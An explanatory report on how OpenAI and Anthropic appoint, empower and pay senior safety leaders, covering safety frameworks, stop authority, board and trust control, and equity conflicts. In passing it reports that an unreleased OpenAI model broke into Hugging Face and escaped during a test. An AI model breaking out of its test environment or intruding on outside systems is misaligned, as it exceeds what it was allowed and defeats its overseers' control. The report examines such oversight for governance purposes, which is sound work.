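# Senior safety leaders at AI companies: appointment, pay, accountability and staff turnover

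## What are the senior safety posts at AI companies?

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the standard examples. Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) defines frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The threshold therefore rises with each more capable release, and a company that doesn't improve its models can drop out of the group.

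Senior safety leaders at AI companies have the main task of assessing or reducing the harm their companies' models could do. Their titles are a poor guide to their work. A "head of safety" may direct research, run tests, build filters for products, or do some of each, and companies rename and merge the posts often enough that any title should be given with a date. The documents these leaders follow are a better place to start.

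### What a safety framework does

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, how it detects them, and which safeguards it must apply when a model has them. The company chooses these safeguards in advance.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain automatic filters against dangerous uses, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the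 associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting this framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Senior safety posts probably exist mainly because someone has to decide whether a standard such as "sufficiently reduced" has been met. Test results do not fully settle the question. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the decision about whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment" drawing on all the available evidence. Anthropic explicitly assigns this task to an official whose duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

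Law is a newer reason for having these posts. OpenAI (2026) published the second rulebook on 28 May to show how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But the law cannot explain how the posts began, because Anthropic issued its first policy in September 2023 and OpenAI formed a preparedness team for the most severe risks that same year, before either set of rules existed. The new rules have also given OpenAI's safety leaders two definitions of disaster. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The second rulebook's definition includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

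A senior safety post can also serve a company's reputation. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, Quartz interpreted the post as a reply to critics who think AI companies treat danger as a matter of opinion, because it would make one person directly responsible for that danger.

### Four kinds of post

The **head of safety research** directs work on alignment (getting a model to behave reliably as its developers intend) and on ways to detect when it does not. OpenAI created the title of VP of Research and Safety in July 2026 and gave it to Mia Glaese, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). The safety teams report to her.

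Some senior safety leaders oversee **testing for dangerous capabilities**, such as whether a model could help a novice make a known pathogen or could break into a well-defended network without human help. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 includes one such post, the Head of Preparedness, but its current form is unclear. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that both sides agree that separate leaders cover separate risks, such as biology and cybersecurity, but disagree about whether this still amounts to a team. OpenAI says these leaders report to its head of safety.

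**Building safeguards for products.** A model that can do harm may still be fit to release if it has enough protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, covers four: alignment training, sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment), safeguards that block dangerous requests or answers, and monitoring. The closest matching post is OpenAI's Head of Safety Systems, which Saachi Jain took on an interim basis in July 2026, though under the previous holder the job also included alignment work and the tests for dangerous capabilities.

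**Checking compliance with the framework.** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the clearest example. Under version 3.4 of the company's policy, in force since 8 July 2026 and still listed as current on 2 December 2026, the officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and receives staff reports of possible breaches. The officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, which is more than a compliance officer usually does. OpenAI has a Chief Compliance Officer, whose title suggests a broader remit covering the company's legal duties in general.

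### The three lines of defence

Banks had to decide who should oversee whom long before AI companies did. They usually use the "three lines of defence", a model for dividing up responsibility for risk that spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The first line makes and sells the product and manages the resulting risks. The second line provides expertise on risk, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board of directors instead of to the executives.

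In a bank, a lending department grants loans, a risk department sets limits and questions loans that look bad, and an auditor checks whether the risk department's figures are reliable. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is running, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report. Directors need the second opinion because most of them work part-time and depend on executives for information.

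The three lines model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett also looked for good studies of whether the three lines together reduce risk and found none. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. For instance, a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though the sample was small and the result measures only perception. Critics add that second-line staff sit too close to the people earning the profits, often lack the skill to challenge them, and can give everyone a false sense of security. The model is therefore more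 useful here for describing who checks whom than as a proven way to reduce risk.

In that scheme, a leader of safety research who also runs model research belongs in the first line. Schuett puts research leads and the executives above them there because they direct the work that creates the risk. People who build safeguards also belong there, since Schuett's examples of how the first line reduces risk include retraining a model on selected data and restricting access to it.

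Capability testers are harder to place because their role depends on whose model they test. They do second-line work if they are separate from the developers and can contradict them. Schuett notes that in practice, the people who develop a model often run the evaluations themselves during training, though a separate team may test it again before release.

Schuett's rule of thumb is that compliance staff are second line if they advise without any power to decide, and first line if they are themselves responsible for ensuring compliance. By this rule, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer falls in both lines, because reviewing contracts and hearing complaints is second-line work, while approving a model's release is a management decision. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by requiring that at least one board member receive any complaint about the officer's own conduct.

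Schuett observed in 2022 that technical safety, policy and governance teams could do second-line work but rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and advised companies against giving them that job. Frameworks have since made risk management an explicit duty of at least the senior people, so the observation may be out of date. It still explains why a safety researcher may never have thought of the work as checking on colleagues.

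None of the four kinds of post is in the third line, internal audit. Schuett found no sign in public information up to 2024 that frontier developers had set up an internal audit function like those at banks. Large technology companies such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, do employ internal auditors, but these have often neglected the risks AI poses to society. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) still treats the function as a design problem, with open questions about what auditors should cover, how much technical access they need, whether they should be employees or contractors, and how often they should conduct audits.

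Companies have brought in outsiders instead. Anthropic has committed to commissioning a review about once a year of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. OpenAI has gone further in one respect. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site on its premises. Schuett counts outside assessors as a supplement to internal audit because they may lack context, may not get sensitive information, and usually see only a snapshot. Working on site should ease the first two problems.

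### One person in two lines

OpenAI's head of preparedness shows that one post can combine first-line work, such as building a safeguard, with second-line work, such as judging whether that safeguard is good enough. The advertised job covered the tests, the scenarios of how harm could come about, and the safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) likewise describes a role that involves both anticipating harms and guiding how the company reduces them.

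Suppose the holder's team builds a filter to stop a model from helping with biological weapons, then tests whether the filter makes the model safe to launch. A bad result delays the launch and means the team's own filter has failed. The holder must report that failure, but also chooses the tests and decides what counts as a pass. Schuett makes the general point that people with strong reasons to release a model may play down worrying results without realizing it. If two people hold the two roles, the second can at least ask what the first left out.

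There is a real case for combining the building and checking roles, because few people can design a good test for a biological-weapons filter, and the people who built the filter know best where it is weak. A separate checker without that knowledge is the ineffective second line that critics of the model complain about. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a related argument when he moved the safety teams under research. He wanted safety to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics answer, The Next Web reports, that a team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product.

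Both points can be true, and which matters more depends on the company's other checks. A combined post is a reasonable way to save resources if an independent team repeats the important tests. Without a working third line, the postholder's judgement may be the last technical check before the executives decide.

### Salary, equity and vesting

Safety leaders receive a fixed base salary in cash and usually equity, which is company shares or rights whose value follows the share price. OpenAI offered its head of preparedness $555,000 a year plus equity. Promised equity vests when the employee comes to own it under a set schedule. For example, a hypothetical safety leader might have a salary of $500,000 and a promise of 40,000 shares, worth $50 each, that vest in four equal yearly parts. After a year she owns 10,000 shares worth $500,000. If the price then doubles and she resigns, she keeps shares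 worth $1 million and gives up 30,000 unvested shares worth $3 million. She may not be able to turn the $1 million into cash, because employees of a company whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange can generally sell only when the company allows it, often in an organised sale to investors. If the company lets her sell 2,000 shares, she receives $200,000 before tax, and the value of her remaining shares still depends on how the company does.

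### Who counts as safety staff

Staff below the senior posts do most of the work, and there is no agreed way to count them. One workable definition of safety staff is employees who work mainly on alignment research, dangerous-capability testing, safeguards or safety policy. But "mainly" is hard to judge, and each company decides for itself what counts as safety work.

In an update on its voluntary commitments for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team, safety and alignment research teams, and platform safety teams that write the usage policies, watch for abuse and act against users who break the rules. Someone interested in the science of alignment would count only the researchers, but the enforcement staff also matter to whether ChatGPT is safe to use. Anthropic groups its public safety goals under security, alignment, safeguards and policy, so a count on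 that basis would include the engineers who protect models from theft. OpenAI treats security separately and has a chief officer for it.

Individual cases are also hard to classify. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026, had previously led transparency work on its safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He counts if the test is team membership, but probably not if it is technical research. Such choices can outweigh real differences in turnover, since ten departures are 20% of a group of fifty but 5% of a group of two hundred. A reorganisation can also change the size of the group without anyone changing jobs.

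## What can a safety leader decide or stop?

Stop authority is the formal power to delay or block the training, internal use or release of a model. A safety leader without it can still persuade whoever has it. OpenAI's safety leaders test and advise, but the chief executive decides. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant decisions, which is closer to a veto.

### OpenAI: a group advises and the chief executive decides

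OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers AI agents that only staff use, if they are a large enough advance, and existing models offered on new terms, such as letting outsiders retrain them.

Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory trial by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways harm could occur, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections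 too weak and propose changes.

The group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and it approves the threat models, which are written accounts of how a capability could lead to mass harm. But only "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, can decide on a release. Its duties include "making all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". Leadership can also act without hearing from the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" a launch by delaying its advice.

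The leader the group advises also appoints its members to one-year terms and picks the chair, who has the final say within the group. Under the framework, the group's recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which makes it harder for the group to recommend outright against a release.

Suppose the group advises delaying a launch by a month to repair a filter against cyberattacks, but the chief executive wants to launch on Friday. The launch can still go ahead. OpenAI must document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, with limits for very sensitive information. But the chief executive doesn't have to answer the group's objection in writing. OpenAI comes closer to requiring an answer in the legal rulebook it published in May 2026, where it commits to documenting why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what could later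 undermine that judgement. That document could still leave out the group's advice to delay.

The head of preparedness has no guaranteed place in this chain. The job advertised in December 2025 was to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE, so the holder would shape the evidence that everyone else reads. That gives the holder real influence, because a chief executive will find it awkward to overrule a well-documented finding that a model helps novices make a pathogen. But the framework's decision rules mention only a "safety organization leader", who oversees the framework together with the advisory group. The chief executive may appoint a safety leader to the group but does not have to. The May 2026 rulebook names the head of preparedness as one of seven parties who may propose changes to it. OpenAI's legal department then determines which changes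 it needs.

When a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The halt still depends on the advisory group, which judges whether the model has reached that level, and the chief executive, who makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are good enough.

Another rule in OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards because of what a competitor does, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI admits the change publicly, and its protections remain stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the rule more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". A safety leader who wants to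 hold a model back may therefore have to argue about a competitor's product as well as OpenAI's own.

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive. It "may reverse a decision" or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports from management.

Directors may not learn of a dispute in time to act. The framework promises the committee "visibility into processes", but does not require management to pass on every recommendation it rejects. The committee can ask for that information, but it has to ask the same executives who rejected the recommendations. It could largely solve this problem by requiring management to report every rejected recommendation routinely.

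Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian news report, that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra. The framework gives it no such role in ordinary cases. The two accounts are consistent if "final" refers to the board's power to reverse management, or if the committee has gained a veto since April 2025. The difference matters to a safety leader because the committee will hear about a serious dispute before launch if it must approve each release, but might not if its review is optional.

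The committee's membership has become more independent. Its original members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it was supposed to oversee. Altman had left by September 2024, when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control, joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board and the safety committee in September 2026. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reported the appointment, and Christiano confirmed both roles on 9 September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He had previously worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He left in 2021 and later founded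 the Alignment Research Center.

In a statement, Christiano puts the risk that AI progress leads to a catastrophic loss of control at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make this risk acceptable, and he says developers should slow down when necessary. A safety leader with an alarming test result therefore has at least one director, Christiano, who already takes the danger seriously and can follow the technical argument without management's help. But one director can't reverse a launch alone. Christiano says his appointment is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and he wants outsiders to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

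At least formally, OpenAI must also satisfy the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides its models in the European Union. That board oversees the most serious risks there, and material changes to the legal rulebook go to it as well as to the safety committee.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026. One reason for it was Astra's skill at cyberattacks. The other, Constantin reports, was that during a test an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

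OpenAI does not seem to have published its replacement Preparedness Framework yet. Its *Safety* news page lists posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, including a revised specification of how its models should behave, but no new framework. The roles set out in April 2025 therefore probably still apply in December 2026.

Those roles had already changed once. The first framework, from December 2023, created a dedicated Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The April 2025 decision rules cover the advisory group, the chief executive and the board, but do not mention the team. Constantin records that the effect of the July 2026 reorganisation on the team is still in dispute. Whatever that effect was, the reorganisation may not have changed anyone's formal right to decide.

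The clearest changes since August concern training. OpenAI now requires close monitoring during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The requirement covers all models at least as capable as its Sol model, and the monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. The company said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

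A binding rule of this kind could change a safety leader's position more than any new title. The main checkpoint today comes shortly before release, when the company has already paid for training and customers may be waiting. A delay may be cheaper at a checkpoint during training. Whether that checkpoint gives the safety leader stop authority will depend on who must accept the documentation and whether that person can reject it.

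### Who had to approve GPT-6 Astra?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model within days.

For a major release, the framework commits OpenAI to publishing the scope and results of its tests and the reasoning for its decision, but not what the advisory group recommended or whether the chief executive agreed. Several steps in Astra's approval are therefore inferred from the rules, and the table marks them as inferences.

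| Step | Who had to act under the April 2025 framework | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Staff, who report the results to the advisory group | Public: OpenAI gathered more evidence and ran extra tests after an earlier warning |
| Rate it Critical | The advisory group, as a recommendation to leadership | The rating is public; the group's part in it is inferred |
| Let development continue | The chief executive or a delegate, once OpenAI had specified Critical-level safeguards | The August pause is public; who lifted it is unconfirmed |
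| Judge the safeguards | The advisory group | OpenAI announced stronger safeguards; the group's verdict is unconfirmed |
| Approve the release | The chief executive or a delegate | The release is public; who approved it, and against what advice, is unconfirmed |
| Review the decision | The board's safety committee, if it chose to | Unconfirmed |

The published reasoning could look much the same whether the advisory group endorsed every step or the chief executive overruled it. The gaps are not evidence that anyone broke the rules, and the committee may have examined the launch closely.

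The timing is more troubling because OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level while the update was apparently unfinished, and the rating announcement still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI therefore seems to have worked out what "Critical" safeguards meant while preparing to release the first model that needed them. A safety leader can hold people to a standard written in advance as a launch date approaches, but this is much harder if those who want to launch are still helping to write it.

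### Anthropic: an officer who must approve

On paper, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a stronger position than OpenAI's advisers have. OpenAI's chief executive can simply overrule the advisory group. If Anthropic's officer refused to approve something, someone would have to persuade the officer, change the rule or replace the officer. Each of these takes effort, and colleagues would probably notice a rule change or a replacement.

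The officer's power in practice depends on who supports them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a co-founder and a director. Daniela Amodei, its president, is also a co-founder and chairs the board. An officer who refuses to approve a model that the founders want to release needs support from other directors, so it matters who elects those directors.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, answers that question. It dates from 26 October 2026 and is still a preliminary version. It divides the votes among several classes of share:

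- The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its share carries no vote on the other matters that go to shareholders.
- A company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold Class F, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
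- Employees other than the co-founders will hold Class E, which they can vote only on "certain limited matters".
- Public investors will hold Class A, with one vote per share.

Classes T, F and E carry no right to profits. Class N is non-voting and mainly for business partners such as Amazon and Google.

On a hypothetical board of seven, the Trust would elect four directors and the shareholders three. The founders could choose all three because they hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote. Public investors gain a real say only when the founders are divided. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, it follows the split among the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A 60–40 split among Class A votes would then become a 60–40 split overall.

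The founders keep this control even if they give away nearly all their stock, and each has pledged to donate 80%. Their share of control lapses only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The Trust's share of control has no expiry date.

Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Anthropic is unusual because a trust with no financial stake picks most of its directors.

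### What this means for an officer who disagrees with the founders

If the officer refuses to approve a model that Dario Amodei wants to release, the officer's best hope is the majority of directors whom the Trust elected. They can back the refusal, tell Amodei to wait or, as a last resort, replace him as chief executive. The founders can't use their 50.1% to remove these directors, because it carries no votes on the Trust's seats. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated public purpose and the people it affects alongside its shareholders' financial interests, so directors have more room to accept a costly delay.

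The Trust can't stop a model itself, but it chooses the directors who can. Replacing a director is a clumsy way to respond to a launch planned for next week, so an officer who wants to stop it has to persuade the directors already on the board.

The Trust's majority may also be less secure than it looks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, employees' votes could decide a dispute between the founders and the Trust, which would give employees more influence than their limited class of share suggests. Safety staff would vote, but so would everyone who builds and sells the models.

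Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds give that view some support. Four of the five seats had trustees in October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Lichtenberg's short biographies mention no work on AI safety, although the prospectus puts it first among the expertise trustees are meant to have.

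Trustees' lack of technical knowledge may matter less than it seems, because they can choose directors who are able to evaluate a model. An experienced outsider may also be quite good at recognising when a management team is making excuses. But someone without technical knowledge will struggle to tell which of two confident experts is right, and a dispute between the officer and the founders would probably require that judgement.

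An officer may well be able to block one badly protected model, but seeking a long pause while competitors carry on would also mean asking Anthropic's founders to abandon the strategy they have described to investors. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and it will slow its work only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

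### Evidence that anyone uses these powers

Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release and put its largest frontier training run on hold. Losing two weeks matters when competitors are close behind, so the episode is good evidence that the company will interrupt training when it is worried enough.

The pause is weaker evidence about safety leaders. OpenAI announced it as a company decision, so it does not show whether a safety leader could have stopped the same run over management's objection. No one stepped in early enough, either. By the time of the pause, one model had already escaped and another had come close to the Critical level. The company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

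At Anthropic, the released models presumably had whatever approvals the policy required from the officer, so outsiders can infer that the officer often agrees with the company. They would learn more from a refusal, but it would probably stay private. If the chief executive accepted it, outsiders would see a late launch or nothing at all. If the company found a way around it, neither the company nor the officer would be eager to say so. The possibility of a refusal can also lead developers to fix a problem before the officer sees it. Having few known vetoes is therefore weak evidence that the officer's veto power is ineffective, and no evidence that it works.

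### Should safety leaders report to the head of research?

Mark Chen argues that placing safety inside research gives it an earlier say. His argument is strongest for the many decisions made long before release. The model that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. A safety leader who helped plan that test could have insisted on monitoring, but an adviser who first saw the model in a pre-release report would have been too late. OpenAI has more recently proposed asking for safety evidence during training, which also supports involving safety early. A safety leader outside research may be able to report more directly to the board but still learn about a dangerous experiment only after it has finished.

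The case against having the safety leader report to the head of research is that the safety leader then depends on the person whose work needs checking. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the training it covers, and researchers usually want all the computing power they can get. The safety leader has to ask the head of research to give up a good deal of it, and the same person may decide the safety leader's budget, staff and promotion. The safety leader may learn which requests the head of research dislikes and stop making them, which is likely to be a bigger problem than open refusals.

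Supporters can reply that only the head of research can provide the computing power, and is more likely to listen to a trusted colleague than to a distant inspector. This is a fair point about requests the head of research might grant, but it doesn't help when the safety leader and the head of research disagree about whether to go on at all, which is when a separate line to the board matters most.

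A company can have safety staff work within research every day and still let their leader take disagreements straight to the board's safety committee. That committee, rather than the head of research, could decide on the leader's pay and dismissal. At OpenAI, any employee can already raise concerns about breaches of the framework, but the framework allows a launch over the advisory group's objection, so that would not count as a breach. A better rule would send every overruled objection to the committee automatically, before the launch, with the chief executive's written reply. The safety leader would then not have to risk a working relationship each time to get an objection to the committee.

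The table compares the formal powers at the two companies, on the rules that appear to be in force in December 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Safety teams report to the VP of Research and Safety | The officer's line manager is unconfirmed; complaints about the officer reach at least one director |
| Stop authority | None for safety leaders by title: the advisory group recommends, and the chief executive or a delegate decides | The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models |
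| Who can overrule | The chief executive can reject the group's advice; the board can reverse the chief executive | The board is the main check on the executives, and the Trust elects most of it |
| Must the company record disagreement? | It must document the group's decision and reasoning, but the chief executive need not reply in writing | Staff can report possible breaches to the officer; a duty to record a refused approval is unconfirmed |

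## How are safety leaders paid, and can pay affect their judgement?

A safety leader who advises delaying a model may own shares that would be worth more if the company released it. The severity of this conflict depends largely on how many shares the leader holds, and companies seldom publish that number.

### What OpenAI offered its head of preparedness

The clearest public figure for a hired safety leader's pay comes from *Head of Preparedness*, the job listing for OpenAI's December 2025 search. OpenAI offered a base salary of $555,000, "generous equity" of an unstated amount, and performance bonuses for eligible employees.

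The new head would oversee the tests and safeguards, lead a small team and make sure that test results directly informed launch decisions. OpenAI wanted someone who was comfortable with "high-stakes technical judgments under uncertainty" and could do good work to tight deadlines. Sam Altman announced the vacancy on X on 27 December, calling it "a stressful job" and warning that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately", according to *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025).

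The terms of employment matter more than the salary. The job was "at-will", which in the United States generally means the employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason. OpenAI also kept the right to change the holder's pay because of "individual performance, team or company results, or market conditions". Such terms are common in American technology jobs, but they are awkward for someone whose advice may delay a product, because a delay can hurt the company results that may affect their pay.

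The salary OpenAI offered looks competitive. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was offering base salaries of $400,000 and more as it competed with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for top researchers and engineers. OpenAI's offer was also close to the $654,167 salary Anthropic's chief executive earned in 2025. Equity therefore matters far more than salary in determining who gets rich at these companies.

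### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Dario Amodei received $18 million in total pay for 2025, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, received $16.4 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026). *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the two had the same salary and that a filing values each one's stock and options for the year at about $13 million. The $1.6 million difference presumably comes from other kinds of compensation.

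These totals greatly understate what the equity could be worth. Gerut calculates that the 2025 awards alone would be worth about $330 million if Anthropic were valued at $2 trillion. The company went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At that valuation, the awards would be worth less than $330 million but still many times the figure in the pay table.

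The Amodeis' salaries have since doubled, to $1.4 million each in July 2026. During the year, the board also gave each of them about 2.9 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once certain conditions are met, and options to buy about 1.4 million shares. At the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) set for its public offering, each person's stock units alone are worth about $244 million.

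Krishna Rao, the finance chief, is a better comparison for a hired safety leader because he is not a founder. He earned $720,250 in 2025. When he joined in 2024, he received options to buy 1.4 million shares, which would be worth about $116 million at the offering price, before subtracting what he has to pay for them. A head of safety might get much less, but Rao's case shows that someone who joins years after a company's founding can end up with equity worth more than 100 times their annual salary.

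Neither Reuters nor Gerut reports the pay of any safety leader who isn't a founder. Gerut explains that the pay tables include only two of the seven founders, the Amodeis, because Anthropic doesn't count the other five as executive officers. A hired safety leader who isn't an executive officer could also receive a large award without the public learning of it.

Safety leaders at Google DeepMind probably face a milder version of the conflict. Its parent company, Alphabet, also earns money from search advertising and YouTube, so delaying one AI model should affect Alphabet's share price less than it would affect the share price of a company that sells little besides AI.

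### The responsible scaling officer's stake

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, taking over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. The policy that took effect in July 2026 sets out the officer's duties but does not name the officer, so it is unconfirmed whether Kaplan still held the post in December 2026.

If he did, the person who must approve Anthropic's models also owned more than 1% of the company. Each founder holds between 231 million and 244 million shares, according to Gerut. At the offering price, a stake of that size is worth roughly $19–20 billion, and a 2% fall in the share price would reduce its value by about $400 million.

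The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their stock isn't legally binding, but if they keep it, their personal loss falls to about $80 million. Their conflict of interest may not fall as much, because a donor who cares about a cause will also mind losing the $320 million meant for it, and may find it easier to justify releasing a model to protect that money than to protect their own.

Anthropic pays all seven founders equally, so the chief executive can't easily give a compliant officer a bigger award, or a difficult one a smaller award, without abandoning a practice the company has described to investors. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant whom Gerut interviewed, called the arrangement unusual and said pay normally becomes more closely linked to people's positions over time. If that happens at Anthropic, the officer's pay could start to depend on the approval of the people whose decisions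 the officer checks.

Anthropic applies a much stricter standard to outsiders who review its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Under its policy, neither the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers, nor anyone above them in that organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Kaplan could not review the reports under that standard, although his own approvals depend on them.

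There are good reasons to treat an insider differently. Almost everyone senior at a young technology company owns shares, and a founder may have more authority than a newcomer to refuse the chief executive. But by having a rule for outsiders, Anthropic accepts that a financial interest can affect someone's judgement of risk, and this is unlikely to be true only of outsiders.

### What a delay costs someone who owns shares

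Suppose a safety leader earns the advertised $555,000 and owns $10 million of her company's shares. She advises a delay after a bad test, the company agrees, and the share price falls by 2%. She loses $200,000 on paper, or 36% of her annual salary. All the numbers except the salary are invented.

Few people would knowingly hide a dangerous result to save themselves $200,000. Money is more likely to affect close calls, and many decisions about safeguards are close. For example, a safety leader might ask whether a test was fair and order another if a filter fails it, but not think to ask if the filter passes.

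The same applies to her staff. According to another OpenAI job listing, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, the preparedness team's work includes setting the targets that safeguards must meet. A team member who owns shares may prefer a target that the next model can reach.

Defenders of equity reply that shares also lose value after an accident, so a safety leader who owns them has a reason to prevent one. Whether this outweighs the cost of a delay depends on three quantities:

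- *d* is the fall in the share price if the company delays.
- *p* is the chance of an accident that the delay would prevent.
- *L* is the fall in the share price if that accident happens.

If her shares are worth *H*, a delay costs her *d* × *H*, and releasing the model costs her *p* × *L* × *H* on average. *H* cancels out, so she is better off delaying whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *d*. If the delay lowers the value of her shares by 2%, the break-even points are as follows.

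| Fall in share price after an accident | Chance of an accident above which a delay saves her money |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 100% | 2% |

If the delay would prevent a 1% chance of an accident that halves the share price, releasing the model would cost her $50,000 on average, compared with $200,000 for the delay, so she would be better off financially if she released it. Most people outside the company would probably not accept a 1% chance of a disaster so that a product could launch on time. If the chance were 10%, releasing would cost her $500,000 on average, and she would be better off waiting.

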